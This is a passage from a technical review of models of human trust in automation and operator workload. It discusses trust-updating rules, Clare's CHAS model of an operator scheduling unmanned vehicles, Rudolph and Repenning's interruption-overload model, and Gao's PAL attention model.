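with an outcome of 0 for a fault and 1 for a fault-free step. Under symmetric updating, g is always 0.1. The fault lowers trust to 0.7 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.63, and the next step raises it to 0.63 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.667. Under asymmetric updating, g is 0.4 for a fault and still 0.1 for a fault-free step, so the fault lowers trust to 0.42. The Bayesian column starts with α = 7 and β = 3, and gives a failure four times the weight of a success. All the values are invented.

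| Point in the sequence | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After the fault | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 fault-free step | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 2 steps | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 5 steps | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 7 steps | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 10 steps | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Trust returns to 0.7 after two steps with symmetric updating, seven with asymmetric updating and ten with Bayesian updating. Recording only the last row could make the first two rules look nearly equivalent.

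The difference grows once trust affects reliance. If the operator has a constant self-confidence of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.1, the operator takes over when trust falls below 0.45 and hands control back when it rises above 0.65. Under symmetric updating, the operator never takes over. Under asymmetric updating, the operator takes over at once and hands control back after five steps. This assumes that the display lets the operator watch the automation while controlling the task by hand. If it doesn't, the operator can't see the fault-free steps, so trust stays at 0.42 after a single fault and the operator never hands control back. In Gao and Lee's version, belief would drift back towards its starting value, which could eventually lead the operator to hand control back.

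### Which models forecast trust best

Guo and Yang compared their model with Lee and Moray's time-series approach and with OPTIMo, a probabilistic model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek. They used data from 39 people who steered four drones, checked the drones' images for threats, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each forecast, they set one person aside and learned the typical parameters from the other 38. Their model's root mean square error was 0.072 on a scale of 0 to 1, significantly lower than the other two models' errors.

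Dekarske and colleagues compared a time-series model with an ordinary regression that used only the automation's current capability. Their 80 participants searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles, helped by software searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of what they found. The searchers' capability varied from trial to trial for one group and stayed constant through each block of 21 trials for the other. The table gives the models' errors in forecasting trust one trial ahead.

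| Model | Capability varies by trial | Capability varies by block |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on current capability | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Time series fitted to the by-trial group | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Time series fitted to the by-block group | 0.094 | 0.048 |

The time-series model cut the error by 31% and 23% when tested on the group it was fitted to. When the researchers applied it to the other group, it was barely better than the regression in one case and slightly worse in the other. That comparison favored the regression, which they had fitted to each group separately. Even so, the order in which people encounter good and bad automation seems to affect the coefficients, and a designer may not know that order in advance.

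More personal models are not always more accurate. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to each person's first session and used them to forecast the second. The population model had the largest worst-case error, as expected, but the pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller worst-case errors than the individual ones. The researchers suggest that people reacted differently in the two sessions, so the individual models had been fitted to quirks that did not last. The groups' small size may also have helped, since the worst error among four people is likely to be smaller than the worst among 49.

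Machine learning can also predict trust. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* compares six regression methods on data from 53 people who did visual searches with AI recommendations over several weeks. A decision tree performed best. It may forecast trust ratings well, but it is harder than an equation to interpret as a theory of why trust changes and to adjust when the design changes.

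Most of these figures overstate what a designer could achieve before deployment. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass distinguish *offline* models, which run from values set in advance, from *online* models, which also use data from the mission in progress, in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*. Guo and Yang's method starts with each new person's ratings from a training session, and Dekarske and colleagues forecast only the next trial. Someone simulating a system that does not exist yet has no such ratings and must forecast a whole mission from the starting values. Small errors can then accumulate, especially if a wrong forecast of trust leads the simulated operator to take over at the wrong time.

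### Whether trust predicts reliance

The main objection to all these models is that people's trust ratings often predict their behavior poorly. If so, even a perfect forecast of trust would be of little use to a designer, who needs to know whether the operator will step in.

The best evidence for a link between trust and reliance comes from experiments that measured both. Lee found that a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. These percentages are for all three predictors combined, so they do not show how much trust contributed.

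Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, tested the link more directly because earlier experiments had contradicted one another. They varied the reliability of a swarm's recommendations to 32 supervisors and found that trust statistically accounted for the change in reliance to a significant degree. With a more reliable swarm, people accepted more of the good recommendations but rejected fewer of the bad ones, which is worrying for human oversight. However, the experiment did not vary trust independently of reliability, so something else that reliability affects could have changed both trust and reliance.

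On the other side, Mangalindan and Srivastava's fitted equation gives trust only a small effect. They model the probability that a person lets the robot continue as

1 / (1 + e^−(aT + bG + c)),

where T is trust, G is engagement in the ball-tracking task, and a, b and c depend on how hard the robot's task is. With engagement at a typical 8.5, a fall in trust from 7 to 4 lowers the probability from 89% to 82% on hard tasks. On easy tasks it stays at 99%. The difficulty of the task matters far more than those three points of trust. The study had only 11 participants, so the exact values are uncertain.

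Risk can also change behaviour without changing trust. In their overview of trust models, Hussein and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on automation less in risky situations, although their trust stayed the same. An operator might think a scheduler is as competent as before but check its work more carefully when a mistake could kill someone.

Modellers reply that their equations predict a weak correlation between trust and reliance when self-confidence varies or operators are slow to switch. In Gao and Lee's model, with a threshold of 0.27 and self-confidence of 0.6, an operator whose trust is 0.5 could be using either mode, depending on which one they were already using. A survey that recorded only trust would not show which mode such operators were using, even if they all followed the model exactly.

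Recent models add other influences explicitly. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, assume that a driver uses automation if at least one of three conditions holds:

trust > θ_T, or perceived risk < θ_R, or workload > θ_W.

Each θ is a personal threshold, so a driver who distrusts the car may still leave it in control when too busy to drive. Sixteen people took a simulated drive through construction zones in a car whose automation never failed, and the researchers fitted 12 parameters for each driver. The model matched several drivers well, but not all. In most cases, trust, perceived risk or a combination of the two explained the switching. Workload mattered for only one driver, perhaps because the participants had no second task.

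The reply is reasonable, but it makes the models harder to refute. With three routes to the same action and a separate threshold for each, a modeller can explain many patterns after the fact. Jeevanandam and Jain also tested each driver's model on the same drive they had used to fit it. A stricter test would be to forecast reliance for new people twice, once with the trust variable and once with only the automation's recent performance, the workload and the operator's current mode. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the designer can leave trust out of the model and avoid measuring it.

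## Building a system dynamics model of one operator and several vehicles

During a mission, trust affects how often operators step in, which in turn affects how busy they are and whether the vehicles search faster. The CHAS model links these steps for the OPS-USERS simulator. To build the model, Clare plotted operators' behavior over time, compared the best missions with the worst, proposed a cause for the difference and expressed it in equations.

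### The experiment behind the model

The data came from an earlier experiment reported in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010). The participants were 30 students and researchers recruited at MIT, only one of whom had military experience. After a tutorial, 15 minutes of practice and a short test, each person ran two 20-minute missions. Participants earned $10 an hour, and the best performer won a $100 gift card.

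Each mission hid ten moving targets. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, describe how the vehicles share out the tasks in an approved schedule and can swap them without waiting for the ground station. The operator can intervene in four ways:

- create a *search task*, which asks the vehicles to look in a chosen part of the map
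- replan, with or without a prompt
- try to force a particular task into the schedule
- change the scheduler's priorities.

Only 20 of the 30 people could do the last of these; the other ten worked with fixed priorities. Of the 20, ten could pick one of five priorities at a time (such as covering new ground or tracking targets), and ten could pick any combination. Everyone flew one mission with constant instructions and one in which the instructions changed every five minutes. The average share of the map searched did not differ significantly between the interfaces or the two kinds of mission, which gives some support to pooling all 60 missions, as Clare did for CHAS.

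### From plots to a causal hypothesis

Clare plotted operators' actions in ten two-minute intervals. Operators tried to force a task into 17% of the schedules they saw at the start of a mission and about 33% after five minutes. The share of the map searched rose quickly and then levelled off. System dynamics modellers call such patterns reference modes and expect a finished model to reproduce them.

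Averages cannot explain why some missions went better than others, so Clare used a clustering program to group the missions by the share of the map searched by the end. The program put 11 missions in a high-performing group and 26 in a low-performing one. High performers created 4.42 search tasks every two minutes, compared with 2.38 for low performers. They also replanned more often but spent less time on each new schedule (4.5 seconds, compared with 7.7).

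That speed explains how high performers did more without being busier. A search task takes about 2.8 seconds to create. Clare later fitted ratios of 0.9 replans per search task for high performers and 1.2 for low performers. At those ratios, creating search tasks and replanning would take up 25% of a high performer's time and 24% of a low performer's.

High performers were also significantly less satisfied with the scheduler's plans, which operators had rated from 1 to 5 after each mission. Across all missions, lower satisfaction was associated with more search tasks (a correlation of −0.39). Nobody had asked the operators about trust, so Clare used satisfaction as a proxy for it.

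Clare used these differences to form what modellers call a *dynamic hypothesis*, a proposal that feedback within the system causes the behaviour in the plots. Earlier work had shown that the scheduler's search method was imperfect and that people could improve on it by sending vehicles to remote areas. Clare proposed that better operators recognised this early, settled on a suitably low level of trust sooner, and therefore guided the vehicles more.

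The ratings support only part of that hypothesis. Operators gave them once, at the end, so they cannot show that anyone's trust fell sooner. Causation could also run in the other direction. The scheduler often lacked the vehicles to carry out every task, and some participants complained that it left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. Operators who created many search tasks would see this more often and might therefore rate the plans lower. High performers may also have been quicker with the interface. Motivation could matter too. Wang and Kosowski define an operator's contribution through interventions in terms of how motivated the operator is to guide the vehicles.

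The choice of performance measure is another difficulty. When Clare grouped the missions by targets found instead of area searched, none of the five recorded operator actions differed significantly between the best and worst groups. Area searched was easier to model, because it changes continuously and operators can see it on the map, but the purpose of the mission was to find and track targets. In the missions with changing instructions, tracking known targets was the top priority from minute 10 to minute 15. An operator who followed this instruction could have searched less of the map and been placed in the low-performing group as a result.

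The hypothesis is still a reasonable starting point, but the experiment alone cannot distinguish it from the alternatives. Doing so requires changing operators' trust and seeing whether their performance changes, as Clare later tried to do.

### The three feedback loops

Clare turned the hypothesis into three loops, which share most of their links.

The *trust loop* is balancing, meaning that it opposes the original change. If the vehicles search more slowly, the operator eventually notices that performance is below expectations and loses trust. The operator then creates more search tasks, which speeds up the search. The loop is balancing because an odd number of its links, three, reverse the direction of change: better perceived performance shrinks the gap between expected and perceived performance, a larger gap lowers the scheduler's perceived capability, and more trust means fewer search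 tasks.

The *expectation loop* is reinforcing. An operator who watches a slow search for long enough comes to regard it as normal. The gap between expected and actual performance then closes even though the search has not sped up, trust recovers, and the operator stops helping. Conversely, a fast search raises expectations and keeps the operator intervening.

The *overload loop* is the reinforcing loop described earlier, in which an overworked operator slows the search, loses trust and intervenes even more. It has almost no effect until the operator is busy about 70% of the time.

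System dynamics modellers avoid using a single link to represent an effect that helps at first and then harms. CHAS therefore represents the benefit of intervening with the trust loop and the harm from overwork with the overload loop. A modeller can then see which loop has more effect on the result at any moment.

The equations fall into five modules: system performance, perception of performance, trust, interventions and workload.

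### System performance: how fast the vehicles search

OPS-USERS divides the map into 4,150 cells and counts a cell as searched once any vehicle has passed through it. CHAS has one stock of unsearched cells, U, and one of searched cells. The flow between them is

coverage rate = (A + H) × U / N.

- A is the speed at which the vehicles would search without guidance, in cells per second.
- H is what the operator adds, which can be negative.
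- N is the total number of cells.

The factor U/N slows the search as fewer unsearched cells remain. This is equivalent to having the vehicles visit cells at random, so when half the map has been searched, half the visits uncover nothing new. The real vehicles, however, return to searched cells on purpose, because a target may have moved there, and CHAS represents those return visits only through this slowdown.

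If the total speed v = A + H stays constant, the number of unsearched cells decays exponentially, and the share searched after t seconds is

1 − exp(−vt / N).

At 3.6 cells per second, a 1,200-second mission gives vt/N = 3.6 × 1,200 / 4,150 = 1.04. The unsearched share is exp(−1.04), or 35%, so the vehicles have searched 65%. They search 41% in the first ten minutes and another 24% in the second ten.

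| Missions | Fitted speed (cells per second) | Calculated share searched | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator always accepts the scheduler's plan | 2.9 | 57% | 56.2% |
| Average of all 60 missions | 3.6 | 65% | 61.7% |
| High performers | 4.9 | 76% | 76.6% |

The first row, which gives the value of A, comes from a mission that Clare ran with an "obedient" operator, who identified targets and approved strikes but created no search tasks and never altered a schedule. Subtracting 2.9 from the other speeds gives an operator contribution of 0.7 cells per second on average and 2.0 for high performers. The fitted speed for low performers was 2.4, so their contribution was −0.5. According to the model, the vehicles would have searched more of the map if these operators had not created search tasks or altered schedules.

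Clare chose each speed to match the same missions, so the agreement in the table doesn't show that the model can forecast new ones. Working backwards from the 61.7% that the average missions reached gives a speed of 3.3, not 3.6, which would cut the average operator's contribution from 0.7 to 0.4. A constant speed is also too simple to fit the whole curve, because it gives too little coverage early on and too much at the end. One possible reason is that vehicles leave the search to track targets as the team finds more of them.

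The finding that low performers did harm is also fragile. Clare describes only one obedient mission, and coverage in the original experiment varied between operators with a standard deviation of 8 to 14 percentage points, depending on the condition. If the obedient mission had covered 50% of the map instead of 56.2%, A would have been 2.4 and the low performers' contribution would have been zero.

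### Perception: what the operator notices and expects

The simulated operator perceives the coverage rate after a delay. CHAS passes the true rate through three successive smoothing steps, which together take a time D, equal to 150 seconds for the average of all missions. If the true rate jumps, the perceived rate hardly moves at first, then climbs, then levels off. The smoothing mostly removes brief fluctuations, which a person might also ignore.

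The operator also has an expected rate, E, which drifts towards the perceived rate, P:

rate of change of E = (P − E) / expectation time.

The expectation time is 190 seconds for the average of all missions. The performance gap is the shortfall as a share of what the operator expected:

G = (E − P) / E.

If the operator expects 4 cells per second and perceives 3, the gap is 25%. Clare treats P, G and E as the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting). This is a very narrow version of the idea, because an operator in CHAS who knows the search rate counts as fully aware, even if a real operator in the same position had forgotten that an aircraft was low on fuel.

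The fitted starting value of E is hard to take literally. For the average of all missions it is 9.8 cells per second, but the simulated vehicles can never search faster than about 5, even with the best guidance and an empty map. Real beginners could have been that optimistic, but it is at least as likely that the fitting program set E this high because a large initial gap was necessary to make trust fall.

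### Trust and interventions: two S-shaped curves

The gap determines how capable the scheduler seems:

C = 1 / (1 + exp[12 × (G − 0.13)]).

All percentages enter the equations as fractions. Perceived capability is 83% when performance matches expectations, 50% at a gap of 13%, and 12% at a gap of 30%. Clare chose an S-shaped curve because earlier research suggested that trust drops quickly once reliability falls below a certain level, and because the curve stays between 0% and 100%.

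Trust, T, then moves towards C by the gap-closing rule described earlier, at a pace set by the trust time. A second S-shaped curve converts trust into search tasks per two minutes, R:

R = 1.9 + 6.1 / (1 + exp[8 × (T − 0.25)]).

A third converts search tasks into search speed:

effect on speed = −1 + 3 / (1 + exp[−2.4 × (R − 2.85)]).

The limits of −1 and 2 cells per second stop the model from producing impossible results, such as vehicles that "unsearch" the map. The curves together give these results for an operator who is not overloaded:

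| Trust | Search tasks per two minutes | Effect on speed (cells per second) | Total search speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 | +0.1 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 3.3 | +1.3 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 5.6 | +2.0 | 4.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from lowering trust from 60% to 40%. A training course that cut it from 80% to 60% would barely change the simulated search. A designer would need to know real operators' trust levels to use this result.

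A more fundamental problem with the trust equation is that C is supposed to describe the scheduler but depends on the performance of the whole team, including the operator. When operators speed up the search with their own tasks, their simulated trust in the scheduler rises. A real operator might instead trust the scheduler less, believing that the search went well only because they kept correcting it.

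An earlier version of CHAS avoided this by having the operator judge the scheduler on how many tasks it left unassigned. Clare removed that part because the model matched coverage, workload, search tasks and replanning equally well without it. That is a sensible way to keep a model small, but none of those four outputs measures what operators think of the scheduler. Gao and Lee's model represents the operator's beliefs about automatic and manual control separately.

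The curves also make operators lose trust for a reason that has nothing to do with the scheduler. Suppose the vehicles keep a steady speed of 3.6 cells per second. The coverage rate still declines as the map fills up, and expectations lag behind the decline. After the early minutes, the gap settles at

speed × expectation time / N = 3.6 × 190 / 4,150 = 16%.

At that gap, perceived capability is only 40%, so a simulated operator comes to distrust a scheduler that works as well as it did at the start. Real operators can see on the map that little remains to be searched, and many would presumably allow for it. This flaw could help CHAS reproduce the increase in interventions later in the mission, but for the wrong reason.

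### Workload: the 70% threshold

Replanning follows directly from search tasks, because the vehicles can only act on a new task once it is in an approved schedule. The average ratio is 1.1 replans per search task. With 6.5 seconds per replan, utilisation is

(2.8R + 6.5 × 1.1R) / 120 + other tasks,

with a maximum of 100%. The 120 is the number of seconds in the two-minute interval. Other tasks are those that the system imposes, such as identifying targets, approving strikes and answering messages. CHAS starts them at 30% of the operator's time and reduces them by 1.2 points a minute, so they end at 6%.

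An operator who creates the average 2.9 search tasks spends 24% of the time on them and on replanning. Total utilisation is therefore 54% at the start and 30% at the end, close to the experiment's fall from about 60% to 30%. The straight line underestimates the imposed tasks in the first two minutes, when they took 39% of operators' time, and doesn't show that they rose again after minute 10, when new instructions allowed operators to destroy hostile targets.

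The operator's effect on search speed is then multiplied by an overload factor:

| Utilisation | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload factor | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

An operator who would add 2 cells per second when fresh adds only 0.8 at 85% utilisation. Clare took the 70% threshold from earlier studies of supervisory control, and the shape of the curve, flat and then falling steeply, from a model of decision-making under stress.

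Multiplication is convenient but gives a strange result when the operator's effect is negative. In the model, an operator who slows the search by 0.7 cells per second does less harm when overloaded, and none at 100% utilisation. Overload would more plausibly add mistakes, a possibility Clare left to later research.

The original experiment provides little evidence about this part of the model, because few operators would have reached the 70% threshold. To reach it, an operator with average replanning times would have to create about 4.8 search tasks every two minutes at the start of a mission and 7.7 by the end.

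### Following one disturbance round the trust loop

In this example, the operator has the delays that Clare fitted to high performers: 210 seconds to perceive a change and a trust time of 60 seconds. Performance has matched expectations for a while, so trust is 83%. The operator creates 2.0 search tasks every two minutes, and the vehicles search at 2.2 cells per second.

Suppose the vehicles have moved back over ground they have already searched, and the perceived coverage rate falls to 25% below what the operator expects. Holding the expectation and the share of unsearched cells constant for the next few minutes isolates the trust loop.

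1. Perceived capability drops from 83% to 19%.
2. Within two minutes, trust falls to 28%.
3. The operator now creates 4.6 search tasks every two minutes, and the search speed rises to 4.9.
4. The coverage rate has more than doubled. It was 25% below the operator's expectation and is now 64% above it.
5. The operator doesn't know this yet. If the improvement came all at once, the operator would perceive 6% of it after one minute, 25% after two and 58% after three and a half.

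Just over two minutes after the improvement, the perceived rate reaches the expected rate. The operator has been creating tasks at nearly the full rate until now, though one with up-to-date information would have slowed down long before. The perceived rate keeps rising because the operator has yet to perceive several minutes of good results. Trust climbs past its starting point, search tasks fall back to about two, and the vehicles slow down. The operator notices this late too, so the cycle repeats.

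The delay causes the oscillation because each correction responds to conditions that have already changed. People make the same mistake with a shower that takes several seconds to warm up. They keep turning the tap towards hot, get scalded, and turn it too far back. In CHAS, the swings usually don't grow, because expectations adjust and each curve has limits.

An operator with a long trust time also hardly reacts to a short disturbance. With the 445 seconds fitted to low performers, the same gap would lower trust only to 68% in two minutes, and search tasks would rise from 2.0 to 2.1. An operator whose trust adjusts quickly gets help to the vehicles sooner but is more likely to overshoot.

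The number of search tasks also oscillated in the real missions, most sharply among high performers. Clare interprets this as operators looking for the right level of trust and intervention, but some of the peaks may have a simpler cause. In the original experiment, as Clare describes it, the simulated command centre sent messages at various times asking operators to create search tasks in particular parts of the map. CHAS has no such messages, so fitting it to these data attributes every peak to trust. Comparing the times of the peaks and the messages would show how much oscillation is left for the trust loop to explain.

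### Which parts rest on data

| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Number of cells, time to create a search task, time to replan | Known from the simulator or measured |
| Load from other tasks | Straight line through measured averages |
| Speed of the vehicles without guidance | Fitted to the obedient mission |
| Effect of search tasks on search speed | Curve through three group averages |
| Effect of trust on search tasks | Curve guided by group averages, with satisfaction in place of trust |
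| Effect of the performance gap on perceived capability | Assumed shape, with neither quantity measured |
| Starting trust and expectations, and the three delays | Chosen to make the model's output match the data |
| Effect of overload | Earlier studies and an earlier model |

Measurements support the physical side of CHAS much better than the psychological side. The curve that converts the gap into perceived capability has the least support, even though every change in simulated trust depends on it. Clare calls the curve "notional" and says that later work should collect data on it.

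For convenience, Clare used satisfaction ratings as the measure of trust and divided them by 5 to get percentages, so the lowest possible rating became 20% trust. Making the lowest rating 0% and the highest 100% would have been just as natural, and a rating of 2 would then mean 25% trust instead of 40%. The 26% trust that high performers start with in CHAS is therefore meaningful only within the model. A designer could not assume that new operators who averaged 26% on a trust questionnaire would behave like Clare's high performers.

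The curve from search tasks to search speed uses recorded behaviour for both quantities, but it has four adjustable parameters and passes through only three points: the low performers, the high performers and the average of all missions, which includes both groups. Clare also formed the groups by how much of the map they searched, so any other advantage of the high performers, such as better-placed search tasks, faster decisions or luck, counts as an effect of creating more tasks. Those advantages could be large, because the correlation between search tasks and coverage across individual missions was only 0.45.

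The effect of a search task also depended on the interface. For the 20 people who could change the scheduler's priorities, search tasks had full weight only while they were set as a priority. If someone chose area coverage alone, the vehicles ignored that person's search tasks and followed their own search method. The same number of search tasks could therefore have very different effects, but CHAS uses one curve for everybody.

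Researchers could measure this curve directly by asking randomly chosen operators to create two, three or five search tasks every two minutes, with the same priorities throughout, and comparing the areas searched. This experiment would give the curve a causal basis without requiring anyone to measure trust.

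## Modelling overload, boredom and the response to a rare emergency

Operators perform badly when they have too much or too little to do. Psychologists often draw this as an inverted U, with the best performance at a moderate level of demand. They call the curve the Yerkes-Dodson law, after two researchers who in 1908 gave mice in a maze electric shocks of different strengths. Others have since applied it to anxiety, motivation, memory and much else. Critics argue that a law with so many uses must rest on vague concepts, and they doubt that the original result applies beyond the maze experiment.

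The curve is awkward in a simulation because its slope changes from positive to negative at the peak. One more task speeds up an operator on the left of the peak but slows down one on the right, so the same link belongs to a balancing loop at one moment and a reinforcing loop at the next. Modellers therefore draw the helpful and harmful effects as separate paths, as Clare did with the trust and overload loops in CHAS, though they need not change the equations.

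Performance also falls for different reasons at the two ends of the curve. An overloaded operator loses track of tasks within minutes, while a bored operator's attention drifts from the screen over an hour or more. Adding a second operator would relieve the overload but leave both people with even less to do on a quiet night. If a model tracks only how far performance has fallen, a designer can't use it to work out which problem to fix.

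### Interruptions that pile up

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models overload, starting from an analysis of the 1977 collision at Tenerife airport. A bomb attack elsewhere had forced a KLM crew to divert there, and the crew was running out of permitted duty time. Narrow runways, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages then disrupted the usual routine. The crew could have dealt with any one of these problems alone, but the captain eventually began take-off without clearance and his aircraft hit a Pan Am aircraft, killing 583 people.

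An interruption in the model is an unexpected outside event that stops someone from finishing a planned action. The model counts interruptions in mental steps, so an aircraft with a severe mechanical fault is worth many more units than one joining the approach as normal. Interruptions that nobody has yet resolved accumulate in a stock, I:

rate of change of I = arrival rate − resolution rate

stress = (I / desired resolution time) / normal resolution rate

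resolution rate = normal resolution rate × f(stress).

The normal rate is 10 interruptions a minute, the desired resolution time is one minute, and f is the inverted U. With 20 interruptions pending, the crew would have to work at twice its normal rate to clear them in the desired time, so stress is 2.

An interruption that someone handles wrongly stays in the stock, so poor performance in one minute adds to the stress of the next. In a laboratory experiment, by contrast, the researcher sets the level of stress, and it stays the same however badly the participant does. The model also differs from CHAS, which keeps no backlog.

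Rudolph and Repenning tested the model with a burst of extra interruptions lasting one minute. When the burst doubled the arrival rate, the backlog rose, the simulated crew worked faster, and everything soon returned to normal. A burst that raised the rate by 120% added only two more interruptions than that, at a normal rate of 10 a minute, but the crew sped up for a while and then slowed down. At about minute seven it was resolving fewer interruptions than were arriving, and the backlog grew without limit.

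### Where the tipping point lies

The hypothetical curve f(stress) = stress × (4 − stress) / 3 shows why such a small difference can matter. On this curve, the operator works at the normal rate when stress is 1, works fastest when it is 2, and resolves no interruptions when it reaches 4. Ten interruptions arrive each minute.

| Interruptions pending | Stress | Resolved per minute | Change in backlog per minute |
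|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| 28 | 2.8 | 11.2 | −1.2 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 32 | 3.2 | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 4.8 | +5.2 |

The backlog has equilibria at 10 and 30 interruptions, but only the lower one is stable. From 28, the backlog falls to 12 in just under seven minutes. From 32, it climbs in about two minutes to 40, where the operator resolves nothing. The tipping point is therefore 30, beyond the peak of the curve at 20. An operator with 25 interruptions pending is already slowing down but will still recover if nothing else goes wrong.

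The safety margin shrinks as the ordinary workload rises. If 5 interruptions arrive each minute, the backlog settles at about 4 and the tipping point is about 36. At 13 a minute, the backlog settles at about 17 and the tipping point is 23. At 13.3, the operator's top speed, the backlog settles at the tipping point, and the slightest disturbance starts a collapse. Rudolph and Repenning interpret the shooting down of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 as a collapse of this kind. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* was fighting gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed, when an unidentified aircraft appeared. The crew had seven minutes to decide how to respond. They mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

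Interruptions that arrive unevenly are dangerous even when their average rate is manageable. In one pair of simulations, interruptions arrived at an average of 10 a minute, with a standard deviation of 1 in one run and 2 in the other. The steadier run survived, while the other collapsed after about an hour. The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations at each of 12 levels of variation. Average survival time fell steeply as variation increased, but chance still had a large effect. At the lowest level, some simulated systems lasted 15,000 minutes and others only 78. A designer who ran a few two-hour trials of such a system could easily see no failures.

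### Why effort stops working

Below the tipping point, working harder succeeds every time, so people learn to rely on it. Past the peak, working harder can cause the collapse. For example, if the invented operator has 24 interruptions pending and aims to clear them in a minute, stress is 2.4, the resolution rate is 12.8 and the backlog shrinks. If a supervisor changes only the deadline, to 45 seconds, stress rises to 3.2, the rate drops to 8.5 and the backlog starts to grow.

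By the same equation, a more relaxed deadline would allow an operator who had just passed the tipping point to recover. Often the deadline can't be relaxed because outside events set it, as they did on the *Vincennes*. The model also includes no penalty for finishing late.

In this situation, Rudolph and Repenning warn against the common advice to pause and rethink an unfamiliar problem, because nothing gets resolved during the pause. They prefer rules that people make in advance and follow without question, such as the time at which Everest climbers must turn back even if they have not reached the summit. The climbers can debate the rule at base camp, while they still have the capacity to think about it.

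The other remedy is to reduce the load. One night on an aircraft carrier, five planes were waiting to land, three of them with mechanical trouble. The crew sent the worst affected plane to an airfield on land, but it ran out of fuel on the way and the pilots ejected safely. The lost plane cost at least $38 million, but the others landed without incident. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that the diversion may have prevented something worse, though we can't tell from one night what would have happened otherwise. In the invented example, an operator with 34 interruptions pending would recover after handing five of them to a colleague. Handing over three would leave 31, still too many to recover.

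This is an argument for designing automation to hold back routine prompts as the backlog grows. The automation would need a signal to act on, and Rudolph and Repenning propose a backlog that keeps rising while the resolution rate first improves and then declines. They present this as an idea for others to test. But the decline may come only minutes before the collapse, so a person reading a chart would probably be too late.

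The argument depends on performance falling under heavy load. If the invented operator's handling rate instead levelled off at 13.3 interruptions a minute, any backlog would eventually clear as long as interruptions arrived more slowly than that. Some evidence supports a fall. In many experiments on information processing, the number of correct responses rose as inputs sped up and then dropped, forming an inverted U. Studies that fail to find this pattern have often looked at chronic stress over weeks or months rather than an emergency lasting minutes.

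Rudolph and Repenning derived the model from case studies and theory, so the 120% burst illustrates a threshold but doesn't estimate where a real crew's threshold would be. They also assumed that people discover errors at once, that every interruption has a known solution, and that none can safely be ignored. In a vehicle search, some tasks expire, such as a request to look at a target that has since moved on, and a modeller who kept them in the stock would predict collapses that don't happen.

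### Too little to do

In this model, idle operators are the safest, because when interruptions are few, only a very large shock can push an operator past the tipping point. The model leaves out how hours of idleness affect attention, so this result may not hold for people supervising highly automated equipment.

Gao addressed that omission in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*. The thesis deals with people who must be present because of regulations or the limits of the automation, but who have little to do most of the time. Drone operators, train drivers, anaesthetists and staff in plant control rooms can all be in this position. Gao first drew a Boredom Influence Diagram, which maps the causes and effects of boredom at work, and then turned it into the PAL model.

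PAL represents the characteristics of the task, the operator's stress and workload, executive control and attention management. *Executive control* means directing one's own thoughts and actions, such as returning one's attention to a display that hasn't changed for an hour. Attention management covers whether the operator attends to the display, attends to something else or switches between them. The model can therefore distinguish how much the task demands from how much attention the operator gives it, whereas a queueing model treats any operator with no tasks waiting as free.

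The difference matters because attention has a history. In a simplified version with invented numbers, attention starts at 90% and drifts towards the 40% that a quiet task sustains, closing the gap with a time constant of 60 minutes:

attention after t minutes = 40 + 50 × exp(−t / 60).

The operator's attention is 70% after half an hour on watch, 58% after an hour and 41% after four hours. When an alarm sounds, the task demands full attention, and the operator's attention climbs back towards 90% with a time constant of two minutes. One minute into the emergency, attention is at 78% in an operator who had been on watch for half an hour and 60% in one who had been on watch for four hours. A curve that converted current demand directly into performance would give both operators the same score, because their workload is the same.

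### PAL's three hypotheses

Gao tested PAL by comparing its output with data from three experiments, each in a different setting.

| Hypothesis | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention decreases under low task load | Searching for targets with unmanned vehicles | Supported |
| Lower attention worsens the response to an emergency | Responding to an accident while monitoring a nuclear power plant | Performance was worse at lower levels of attention |
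| The harm is greater when the task is difficult | Tracking targets in a defence task | Lower attention had a larger effect on the difficult task |

All three results went in the expected direction, and Gao concludes that PAL is a general theory of behaviour under low task load. The variety of settings is a strength, since a model fitted to one simulator would probably not fit a control room as well. But each setting tested a different part of the theory. The vehicle search supports the decline in attention, and the nuclear experiment supports its effect on the emergency response. A designer of a new control room would want the whole sequence tested in one setting, from low task load to a lapse of attention to a mishandled alarm.

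Predicting the direction of an effect is also easier than predicting its size. A designer choosing between two-hour and four-hour watches already knows that the longer one is probably worse, so the model is useful only if it can predict how much worse.

The nuclear result has another possible explanation. People who care less about the task may both let their attention wander and respond badly to an accident, so the wandering may not have caused the poor response. To rule this out, researchers could randomly assign people to a quiet or moderately busy watch and then give everyone the same emergency.

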